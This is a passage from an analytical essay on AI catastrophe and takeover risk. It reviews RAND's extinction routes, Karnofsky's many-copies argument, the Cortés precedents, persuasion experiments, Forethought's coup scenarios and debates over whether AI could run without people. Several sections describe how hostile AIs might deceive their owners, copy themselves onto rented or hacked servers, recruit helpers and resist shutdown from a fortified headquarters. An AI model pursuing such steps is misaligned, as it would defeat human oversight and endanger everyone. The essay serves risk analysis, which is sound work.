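The models in the two experiments came from the same period, so better models do not explain why AI helped so much more with work on a screen than in the laboratory. The laboratory work itself was probably a large part of the difference. The way people used AI may also have contributed, since Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often did better than beginners using them. An AI that directed its own helpers might reduce this problem, because it would decide what to check and what to ask for. It could also look for a trained biologist rather than a beginner. Neither experiment tested these possibilities.

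The laboratory result is also out of date. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks of the trial, and by the following May the longest measured time horizon was at least seven times GPT-5's. A member of the trial's team, writing for METR (2026), says four leading models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year. The same researcher would like a new trial every six months, and separate trials of how much AI helps experts.

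Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with models from 2026. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier and much smaller trial, in which Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular small protein. It had only about ten participants, too few for a firm result. The newer evidence comes from written plans. In a 2026 Anthropic test, biologists with doctorates who had AI scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

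An improvement in beginners' laboratory results would increase the danger by a smaller proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found that AI improved success fivefold. An attacker needs more than laboratory skill. Hong and colleagues, for instance, supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Even a terrible outbreak would fall far short of killing everyone.

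### Changes to the climate

Vermeer does not think that ordinary global warming could cause extinction, even if AI made it worse, because people would move to places that were still habitable, as far as the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. His team estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

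Living in scattered, remote places protects people from bombs and infections, but it would not protect them here. RAND's researchers therefore called this route "a true extinction threat" and a potential disproof of their hypothesis. They did not say that AI had disproved the hypothesis, because it was unclear how AI would help to cause such an extinction.

The hard part is making that much gas without being stopped. Vermeer says the quantity is less than the world's annual production of plastic. That makes it physically possible, but the plastics industry is vast, and a secret industry one hundredth of its size might need most of a century. Throughout that time, the attacker would have to hide the factories, their purpose and any effect on the atmosphere from international monitoring.

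This route has a very long execution time in the formula from the previous section, so it is unlikely to set the earliest date of a catastrophe, even if AI already has most of the skill it requires. An attacker that could build factories much faster than people do, or did not have to hide them, would need less time.

### Four requirements

RAND's researchers identified four things an AI would need on any of these routes. It must aim to cause extinction, and it must control the physical systems that do the damage, such as weapons or chemical plants. It must also be able to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid discovery, and to keep working when nobody is left to maintain it. Vermeer says an AI lacking any of the four would fail, but he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all of them, perhaps without intending to.

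The list fits a hostile AI acting alone better than it fits people using one, because a human attacker could supply the objective and the AI would only have to obey. The ability to keep working without human maintainers matters most with a pathogen, because somebody would have to pursue the survivors. Gases that stay in the atmosphere for centuries would need much less attention after release. The researchers' separate list of minimum requirements for the climate route, as reported by The Sociable, does not include survival without people.

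Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, limiting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving surveillance for pandemics and researching AI safety. The first three would make extinction harder for any attacker, human or AI, to cause. He does not conclude that governments should halt AI development, because people value its benefits and he considers the danger highly uncertain.

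### Whether control would come first

The Existential Risk Observatory argued in a reply a month after RAND's report that the researchers had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three routes. It said they had, in effect, tried to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves.

This is a fair criticism of any claim that extinction is impossible. The work on the three routes is still useful, though, because some of the obstacles would apply to other methods too. Any weapon would have to reach people on remote islands and people in hiding, or the attacker would have to go after them. A new method would avoid this problem only if it spread everywhere by itself, as the gases do.

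The Observatory's other, more damaging argument is that control is easier to achieve than extinction, so an AI trying to kill everyone could take control first and then kill people by any means.

An AI that already ruled the world would avoid most of the obstacles that RAND's researchers found. It would no longer need to keep the chemical factories secret, and isolated communities would be safe only until it sought them out. It might not even need to intend extinction. Vermeer is confident that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, which is reasonable while people are able to resist. But humans have driven many species to extinction just by taking over their land, and an AI that ruled the world might do the same to humans.

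RAND's researchers deliberately studied only extinction, so their conclusion is compatible with the Observatory's. But we can't infer much about how soon a takeover could happen from how hard it is to cause extinction directly.

The Observatory cites the Netherlands in 1940 to show how few deaths control requires. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the country of nine million then surrendered. That is roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. The Observatory concedes that the Dutch perhaps did not fight very bravely, but says there are many other examples.

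The Netherlands was conquered by a ground invasion as well as by bombing. The German army had already been fighting inside the country for four days, and more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the campaign. The bombing showed what would happen to other cities if the fighting went on. Over the following year, German bombs killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain, over six times the share of the population killed in the bombing of the Netherlands. But no German army had landed in Britain, and it did not surrender.

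The Dutch surrender was also reversible. The government continued the war from London, and Allied armies freed the country five years later. An attacker trying to take over the world would have to defeat the allies as well. The example does support the narrower claim that an attacker with overwhelming force may need to kill very few people before the rest give in. Germany had spent years building that force. An AI with no army would have to acquire one or gain control without it.

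## Taking control without killing everyone

An AI that began with no army might still gain control by inventing something no army could resist, or by running so many copies of itself that they outnumbered their opponents. Nick Bostrom argued that superior technology could be enough, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley have pressed that argument hardest. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Cold Takes, the blog of Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that numbers could be enough. If Karnofsky is right, AIs no more capable than skilled humans could take over, which is a lower threshold than most people assume.

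Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that all such AIs want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it, and asks only whether they could win. People disagree about the odds even if AIs do try. In 2021, Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that AI systems whose power-seeking had already caused a trillion dollars in damage would go on to disempower nearly everyone.

### Superior technology

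Bostrom imagines an AI with "cognitive superpowers". It could hack into software all over the world, manipulate people, make a fortune and design cheap, quickly built weapons that could defeat armies. It could also plan better than people, so it would avoid any attempt to take control that they were likely to detect and stop. Skill at AI research may matter most, because an AI that could improve itself might acquire the other abilities later.

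In June 2022, Yudkowsky described one way a very powerful AI could kill everyone. *Contra EY*, a reply posted about a week later, quotes the example at length. The AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then pays or persuades somebody to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds artificial bacteria that copy themselves, spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky offers this as the least such an AI could do, and expects a real one to find something better. Nobody has built anything like this weapon. The example ends in extinction, but an AI with such a weapon could also use it to threaten people into obedience.

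In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think an AI could do this using human industry, without first building a civilisation of its own with mines and factories. They think existing robots could build better robot factories, and existing laboratories could make the AI's biological machinery, until it no longer depended on people.

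### Very many copies

Karnofsky's argument needs no superweapon. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI can immediately run a great many copies. A footnote to the Cold Takes post gives the calculation:

1. Training the AI takes about 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic).
2. Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second.
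3. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is enough to run one copy for about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year.

The AI copies would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1, and would equal between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each computer. Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

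He took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates, partly by comparison with the human brain, how much computing power human-level AI would need. He chose values that fit human-level AI arriving early, around 2036. He assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Her central estimate, with the same training run, would give 30 million copies.

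Several of the inputs look different now. Karnofsky noted that there would be more copies if the AI arrived later, which implies fewer if it arrives earlier. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expect that in 2027 an AI will be able to do all AI research better than people, and nobody has publicly reported a training run close to 10³⁰ operations. If 10²⁸ were enough, the same calculation would give three million copies, about as many as there are people in the US armed forces. The computation needed to run each copy has also become harder to state as a single number, because today's models do better work when they reason for longer before answering. If each copy needed ten times as many operations per second, there would be a tenth as many copies.

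Readers of the post objected that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run copies with. Karnofsky replied that investors would gladly pay to run an AI once it had proved itself. This objection has become weaker since 2022, because AI companies have built enormous data centres to serve their customers. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. That is still only one for every 1,500 in Karnofsky's calculation. At the other extreme, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) estimates that an AI company could run between one and ten billion copies by 2030, if AI became as efficient as the human brain. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

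These estimates range from a few million copies to ten billion, and it is also unclear how a copy compares with a person. Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on comparisons with human populations, because they doubt that one copy will ever be much like one person. Copies of a single AI may all make the same mistake, whereas three hundred million people have different training and experience, so some of them will notice what others miss.

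### Money, computers, helpers and safety from shutdown

A large population of hostile AIs would still run on computers that people own and can switch off. Karnofsky describes steps they might take to change that, some much easier than others.

Making money is probably the easiest part of taking control, since an AI could trade on financial markets, sell inventions or do remote work without a body. Keeping the money is harder because banks ask who owns an account and governments can freeze accounts.

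An AI could rent servers through a human helper or by impersonating a customer, because renting them doesn't require anyone to appear in person. It could also break into computers, and evaluators already test whether models can break in and copy themselves. Karnofsky's third possibility is that the AIs stay where they are and deceive their owners. A company might see convincing evidence that its AIs were working hard on its products while they were using its data centre for their own plans. However, the best models need many specialised chips, and most of those are in data centres whose owners have strong reasons to monitor how customers and employees use them.

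Karnofsky thinks the world could be even more vulnerable if people built few AIs, because one that escaped would find plenty of spare computing power and little competition for it. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". But such a world would also have fewer robots and automated weapons for an AI to take over, so an AI that made many copies of itself might find it harder to do anything with them.

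Human helpers could sign leases, own buildings and do physical work. An AI might recruit them by paying them, deceiving them or honestly promising to treat them well once it was in charge. But anyone it approached might report it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in 1,000 would agree to help and one in 100 would go to the police. To find ten helpers, the AI would have to approach about 10,000 people, and about 100 of them would report it. An AI that posed as an ordinary employer would attract far less suspicion, but its employees would do only what seemed ordinary to them.

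An AI would gain more control by influencing institutions than by having a few helpers. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might threaten a political leader or the head of a company that runs many AIs. But an AI that blackmailed a minister would gain only the minister's powers. Authority is divided among courts, legislatures and rival politicians partly to stop any one person from taking all of it.

Resisting shutdown is the hardest of these steps. If people realised what was happening, they could cut the power to the few places where most of the AIs were running. The AIs would therefore need what Karnofsky calls a headquarters, a property where they could safely run servers, build factories and make weapons. There might be several headquarters, some underground, and human allies might own them on paper. Once a headquarters was dangerous enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate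 to attack some small countries.

A government that did not dare to attack an AI's fortified site could still blockade it. Vladimir Putin has a large army and thousands of nuclear warheads, far more than an AI with one such site would have, and he has not been able to impose his will on Ukraine. Karnofsky answers that AIs elsewhere would join in, so people would get little use out of their own servers and robots just when they needed them.

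That answer assumes that the AIs cooperate, which they might not do if their goals differed. Karnofsky thinks AIs built in similar ways may well have similar goals, but he does not claim to know.

He also expects some warning signs, though perhaps not enough. Rebels often behave until they see a chance to win, and then a revolution spreads quickly. The comparison is imperfect because a large part of the population has something to gain in most revolutions, while almost everyone would have a reason to oppose an AI takeover.

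### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases in which a small force defeated a much larger one. Kokotajlo used them to answer people who argue that an AI could take over the world only if it were more powerful than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, and two years later he had taken the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men in Peru. The Inca ruler Atahualpa, with an army of about forty thousand nearby, felt safe enough to meet the Spaniards, who ambushed and captured him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean and by 1513 had given Portugal control of much of the ocean's trade.

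Kokotajlo concluded that a force with a modest lead in technology, together with experience and cunning, can conquer a region thousands of times its size. He warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. He has since read several histories of the conquests and still holds the view.

The cases are less surprising given the conquerors' allies. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* cites divisions within both empires as one reason for the Spanish victories, along with horses, firepower and audacity. Most of the soldiers who fought on Cortés's side were local people with grievances against the Aztecs, so his six hundred Spaniards were largely leading one part of an empire against another. Probably the most useful lesson of the three cases is that an AI might do the same with human factions, though it would have to find people willing to accept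 it as an ally.

Disease also helped. Smallpox swept through the Aztec capital in 1521 and badly weakened its army, as Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* describes. In Peru it had killed the previous emperor and his heir before Pizarro's conquest, and a civil war followed. Kokotajlo replies that the Portuguese had no such help, that Cortés had won his main allies before the epidemic, and that even an empire that had lost 90% of its people would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. But a state that loses most of its people also loses commanders, officials and harvests, so its power may fall by much more than 90%.

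The technology gap may also have been larger than Kokotajlo suggests. Aztec and Inca armies had no horses or steel and had never fought anyone who had them. Portuguese ships could beat any others in the Indian Ocean.

Kokotajlo argues that three such victories so close together were unlikely to be luck. But he chose them because they were victories. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with much the same equipment as Cortés, and only four of them survived. Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. We would need to count failures like these to estimate how often a small force wins.

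Unlike people facing an AI, the Aztecs had not built Cortés, could not read his messages and had no way to switch him off. But an AI could copy itself, which Cortés could not do. The historical cases show that a conqueror need not be stronger than everyone else combined if it can divide its opponents and act before they understand what it is. They give little idea of how large a lead an AI would need.

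### Why an untested plan might fail

Critics of the argument from technology doubt that more thinking would speed up science much. Researchers often have to wait for data, instruments or materials, so millions of AI scientists might spend most of their time waiting for the same few laboratories. *Contra EY* cites a finding that the research effort behind computer chips has had to grow 18-fold since 1971 to keep chips improving at the same rate.

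Their defenders reply that AIs could remove some of these delays too, by building the instruments and running the experiments. AIs would also share results faster than people do, and better simulations might replace some experiments. The time saved probably depends on the field. Mathematicians need no laboratory, but finding out how a drug affects people over ten years takes ten years, unless researchers guess from something quicker to measure.

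New weapons also take a long time to build. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to get from first design to large-scale production. Governments can move much faster in an emergency. In the Second World War, Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet in 143 days, but its engineers could draw on decades of experience with aircraft. *Contra EY* argues that an AI with a radically new weapon would be in the position of the Wright brothers, who needed four years to build a working aeroplane.

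Inventors find most of the faults in a design when they test it. An AI that skipped testing would risk everything on its machine working the first time. If the machine failed, people might destroy every computer capable of running the AI. Testing would require laboratories and human workers, and each test would give somebody another chance to notice. *Contra EY* estimates that an AI would take at least 30 years to build machines it could rely on instead of people.

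This estimate rests on the speed of human inventors, who were often not trying very hard. The essay counts 63 years from an early submarine to the first one that sank a warship, but nobody worked on the problem continuously during that time. An AI would start with all of modern physics and could pursue many technologies at once, and it would need only one of them to work after few tests. One commenter on the essay expected people to survive for less than a year after the arrival of an AI that could plan as well as an accountant. Neither that figure nor the 30 years comes from a detailed study.

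Some of the essay's evidence is also out of date. Its argument that AI could not yet design complicated biological machinery relied partly on the limits of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 could not predict how proteins fit together with other kinds of molecule. AlphaFold 3 could by 2024, although predicting a structure is still much easier than designing a factory out of proteins.

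The objection is strongest against sudden, secret plans like Yudkowsky's and weaker against an AI that people trust. *Contra EY* itself ends with a takeover in which an AI spends decades persuading people to let it run experiments and supply chains, supposedly to raise living standards, and kills everyone when it is ready. Its testing would be slow but would not look suspicious. In the earlier formula for the earliest date of a catastrophe, the essay adds 30 years to the execution time but does not change the threshold.

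Plans that rely on hacking and persuasion would need less physical testing, because an AI could practise both on a computer. But it could not rehearse a whole takeover, in which thousands of people would react to one another as well as to the AI.

### Persuading people

Sceptics also doubt that an AI could lead large numbers of people. Napoleon and Genghis Khan inspired loyalty through their presence and their victories, and an AI that sends text messages has neither. If it used a human front man, it would depend on him, and he might turn against it. However, many advisers in history have held power through a ruler, although some lost it as soon as the ruler stopped listening. AI systems also get a lot of practice at communicating with people, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and talk to hundreds of millions of people every week.

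The best evidence on how persuasive AIs have become comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, since revised), which analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, and then rated the proposal again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

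| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up in favour, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

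The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When it had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at spotting false claims.

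In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

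These results are impressive but a long way from control of a state. Participants had agreed to a paid conversation with a stranger, nobody argued the other side, and 21 pence is very little to give away. The experiments tested nothing like recruiting a conspirator, who has to break the law, keep a secret for months and risk prison while friends and officials urge the opposite. An AI would also have to reach the people it wanted to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that identity checks may increasingly prevent this.

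But an AI might not need to convert a whole population. It could talk to the same person every day, which might keep the effect from fading, and it could look for the few people who are unusually easy to influence. Its advantage in speed would matter less with a general or a minister, who can stop reading. The experiments therefore make it more plausible that an AI could recruit helpers or swing a close election, but they provide much less evidence about whether it could make officials and soldiers obey.

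### Starting with lawful power

Forethought considers what a head of state, a military officer or the head of an AI company could do with advanced AI in its report on coups. Such a person already has most of what Karnofsky's AIs would have to acquire, including money, computers, staff and a legitimate reason to give orders, and a president already commands an army.

The main thing a would-be dictator lacks is enough people who will obey an illegal order. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in established democracies, where soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution. AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the soldiers. Forethought describes four ways in which somebody might use military AI to seize power:

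- A leader persuades the armed forces to buy robots that put his orders above the law.
- The head of an AI company has its AIs build a secret loyalty to him into later systems, which the armed forces then buy.
- Somebody with far better hacking tools than anyone else takes over military robots that are already in service.
- A company or an official secretly builds a new robot army.

Only the last of these would work if the armed forces had not already automated much of their fighting. But the army would not have to consist entirely of robots. Some past coups succeeded with just a few battalions, because the plotters kept the other forces from intervening.

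A leader could also take control without robots. AI could help him win elections, find weaknesses in the constitution, watch his opponents and replace civil servants who might refuse orders or leak. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers selectively against his enemies.

Forethought focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts, and says present systems fall far short of that. But the level of AI needed to take control is probably lower for a president than for an AI acting alone. To command a loyal robot army, a president needs machines that can do a soldier's job and won't refuse orders, but not a superhuman strategist or a new kind of weapon. Each institution that hands work to obedient machines lowers the level needed a little further, even if nobody is planning a coup.

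The execution time could also be short. Armies may spend years buying robots for ordinary military reasons, and a plotter who waited until they had finished might then carry out the coup in a day.

Forethought thinks good rules could greatly reduce the danger. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, make sure no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup, and require systems to refuse illegal orders. This last requirement is hard to write because in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal. A popular leader might also weaken the rules before anyone realised the motive.

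A coup in one country would not give its leader control of the world, because other governments would keep their armies and, in some cases, their nuclear weapons. Forethought argues that the country with the best AI might gain such a lead that whoever ruled it could dominate the rest, but this requires much more capable AI than the coup does. If the AI systems had hidden goals, they could also help the coup leader remove every human check on the government and then take power from him.

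## Whether AI could survive without people

An AI that had removed every human check on its power would still need people to maintain its power stations, chips and machines. To keep running, it could not kill those people until it could replace them. RAND's researchers had this limit in mind when they listed survival without maintainers among the things an AI would need.

Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI, replied that both sides can lose a conflict, and that if everyone fell over dead in a world like the present one, the AI would probably have doomed itself too.

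### What an AI would have to replace

Data centres take their electricity from a grid. People run the power plants that supply it, and other people make replacements for the parts that break. AI Impacts estimates that the specialised processors that run most AI last about five to seven years, so even an AI with a secure electricity supply would run out of working chips within a decade unless it could make new ones.

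Cotra, whose estimates of computing power Karnofsky used, writes that to make chips, robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print circuits using light. They would also have to construct buildings for the chips and new power stations to run them. AI Impacts points out that only a few companies, scattered around the world, can do each step in making the best chips. Much of what their engineers know is unwritten, learned from colleagues and by experience, and rival companies have found it hard to copy.

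An AI might work out how to survive without people, but it could not be confident of success without practice. AI Impacts thinks practice would expose it, because people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than they would discover its hidden goal. That is true of an AI acting in secret, but it is less reassuring if companies hand their factories over to AI because automation is cheaper, since the practice would then look like ordinary business.

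One reader complained that AI Impacts had overstated the difficulties because it never tried to solve them from the AI's side. Some partial solutions are easy to find. An AI could run a tenth of the world's chips at a time and keep the rest as spares. If each chip ran for six years, the supply would last about sixty years, provided that the stored chips stayed in working order. Solar panels need no fuel and last for decades. An AI with a modest number of good robots might therefore live on what people left behind while it learned to make chips. It would survive only if it learned in time, but it would not need a complete industrial economy on the day it attacked.

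### Two forecasts

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Such a population would have to grow as well as survive. At first it might run more copies on the same chips by improving its software, but eventually it would need more chips. Over the long run it would also have to find new raw materials, cope with its own pollution and protect its power grid from solar storms.

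Whether AI counts as self-sufficient depends on what people have built as well as on how capable AI is. An AI that could run every power station in the world does not count as self-sufficient while people still run them. Cotra doubts that this distinction will matter for long. She expects the AI industry to adopt the necessary automation within a couple of years of it becoming possible, because the industry faces few rules and people in it like new technology.

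On 5 January 2026 she wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would exist within ten. By that estimate, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI could probably carry on for centuries.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this very unlikely. In a debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen. If Lee is right, AI will probably need people into the 2070s, rather than only until 2036 or earlier, as Cotra's forecast implies.

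### Hands and repairs

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots exist but are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them, as it was with self-driving cars, so better AI would make existing robot bodies much more valuable. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for a machine than dancing, even though dancing looks impressive.

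The roboticist Rodney Brooks takes a similar view in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Collier summarised his argument as being that robots lack the necessary sensors. If robots cannot feel what a hand feels, engineers cannot record the data an AI would need to learn to use a hand. The usual reply is that machines may not need to copy people. Self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for the weaknesses of their cameras, and a robot might similarly combine a crude sense of touch with other kinds of sensor.

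Experts differ widely on how long this will take. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that the problem was a few years from a solution, while Brooks wrote six months later that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, as Scientific American reports. Since then, the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot has put robots to work in factories. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports the company's claim that the robots tell good products from faulty ones without error, and that each new workstation takes one or two weeks to set up, compared with four months for the first. If the claim is accurate, the robots are doing real factory work, but this work tests their sight more than their touch.

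In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving thinks people worry too much about robots' hands. He notes that amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch, and that operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. In both cases a competent mind made up for a crude hand. Factories could also change their tools to suit robots. Lee partly agrees, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if somebody fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

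Reliability worries Lee more. A prototype robot may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Six years before the debate, Lee watched delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots are not everywhere. He isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects that repairs, human maintenance and thin profits all played a part. Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99% of situations ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

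These examples are good evidence that physical products spread slowly when people develop and sell them in the usual way. They are weaker evidence about the world Cotra is forecasting, which has much better AI. But better AI cannot shorten the time a motor must run to show whether it lasts ten years.

### Unwritten know-how and the incentive to automate

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists in Taiwan each know something like the exact settings that keep one machine from malfunctioning.

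Cotra gives two answers. AI companies may already have trained their systems on this work, because automating it is profitable. Or AI may become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The second answer would cover jobs nobody had thought to automate, but it assumes a large advance in how quickly AI learns. The AI would also need spare time and materials to make mistakes, which it might not have if its power stations were failing.

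Collier suggested that a chip factory with no staff would be hugely profitable. Lee was less sure, because its owner would save some salaries but might not get chips any faster. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones, can produce, and a shortage of trained workers is one obstacle to expanding elsewhere. Lee accepted that more factories would be profitable but wondered whether the scarce resource was physical labour or know-how.

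The case for automation is strongest for chips and weakest for the thousands of ordinary products that go into them, because nobody has much reason to train an AI specifically to make one kind of valve. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn many such jobs at once, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay-writing together. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of the work and hire people for the rest, because a robot bolted to the floor can do most of a job cheaply if a person brings it parts and repairs it.

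Whether AI could survive without people is probably the most important point in dispute. An economy can grow enormously while still depending on people, so a boom in robot production would not be enough to show that AI could survive alone. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, since everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the last one. If those people died, the same economy might stop within weeks.

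In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates three milestones. An industry reaches *adequacy* when its machines could produce anything without people, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would do more harm than removing the people, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. No major industry has reached even adequacy. Combine harvesters have transformed farming, but they would sit idle without people. For AI to be barely self-sufficient, every industry needed to produce and run it, from mines to data centres, would have to reach adequacy.

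She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years after that. Later systems could learn mining or electrical engineering from far less data than today's systems need. She thinks the main remaining work would be installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

### How many people an AI would still need

An AI might manage with a fairly small human workforce long before it could do without people entirely. Cotra imagines a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces, with an AI supplying the expertise and telling them what to do. Millions of robots would do most of the physical work.

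Lee agrees that an AI could run a society through people with earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. He thinks it would take far more than a thousand people, and at first suggested tens of millions. People all over the world climb telephone poles, cut down trees and crawl under floors to connect cables. If a factory needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots cannot. When Cotra pressed him on whether a few thousand people might be enough, he said no, but admitted he did not know the true number.

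Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI population running. She would like someone to estimate the number carefully and track it as it falls, because the danger changes with it. An AI that depends on tens of millions of workers is vulnerable to strikes, sabotage and the politics of many countries, whereas one that depends on a few hundred could coerce them or find that many willing helpers.

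### How long it would take to build the robots

Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of human or robotic bodies. Lee talks of 100 million to a billion robots. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double their output every year. They would have made 1 million in total after about 7 years and 100 million after about 13. Doubling every six months would cut these times roughly in half. The table also covers a first-year output of 50,000.

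| Starting output | Output doubles every | Time to 1 million robots | Time to 100 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 a year | 12 months | 6.7 years | 13.3 years |
| 10,000 a year | 6 months | 3.8 years | 7.1 years |
| 50,000 a year | 12 months | 4.4 years | 11.0 years |
| 50,000 a year | 6 months | 2.7 years | 6.0 years |

The higher figure is closer to the present. Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 humanoids in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports over 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and projects more than 50,000 for the whole year. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports 19,100 for the half-year but projects 60,000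 for the whole year.

Lee said in the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number is rising quickly, but robots that can only entertain people would bring AI no closer to independence, however many there were. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of the robots went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses.

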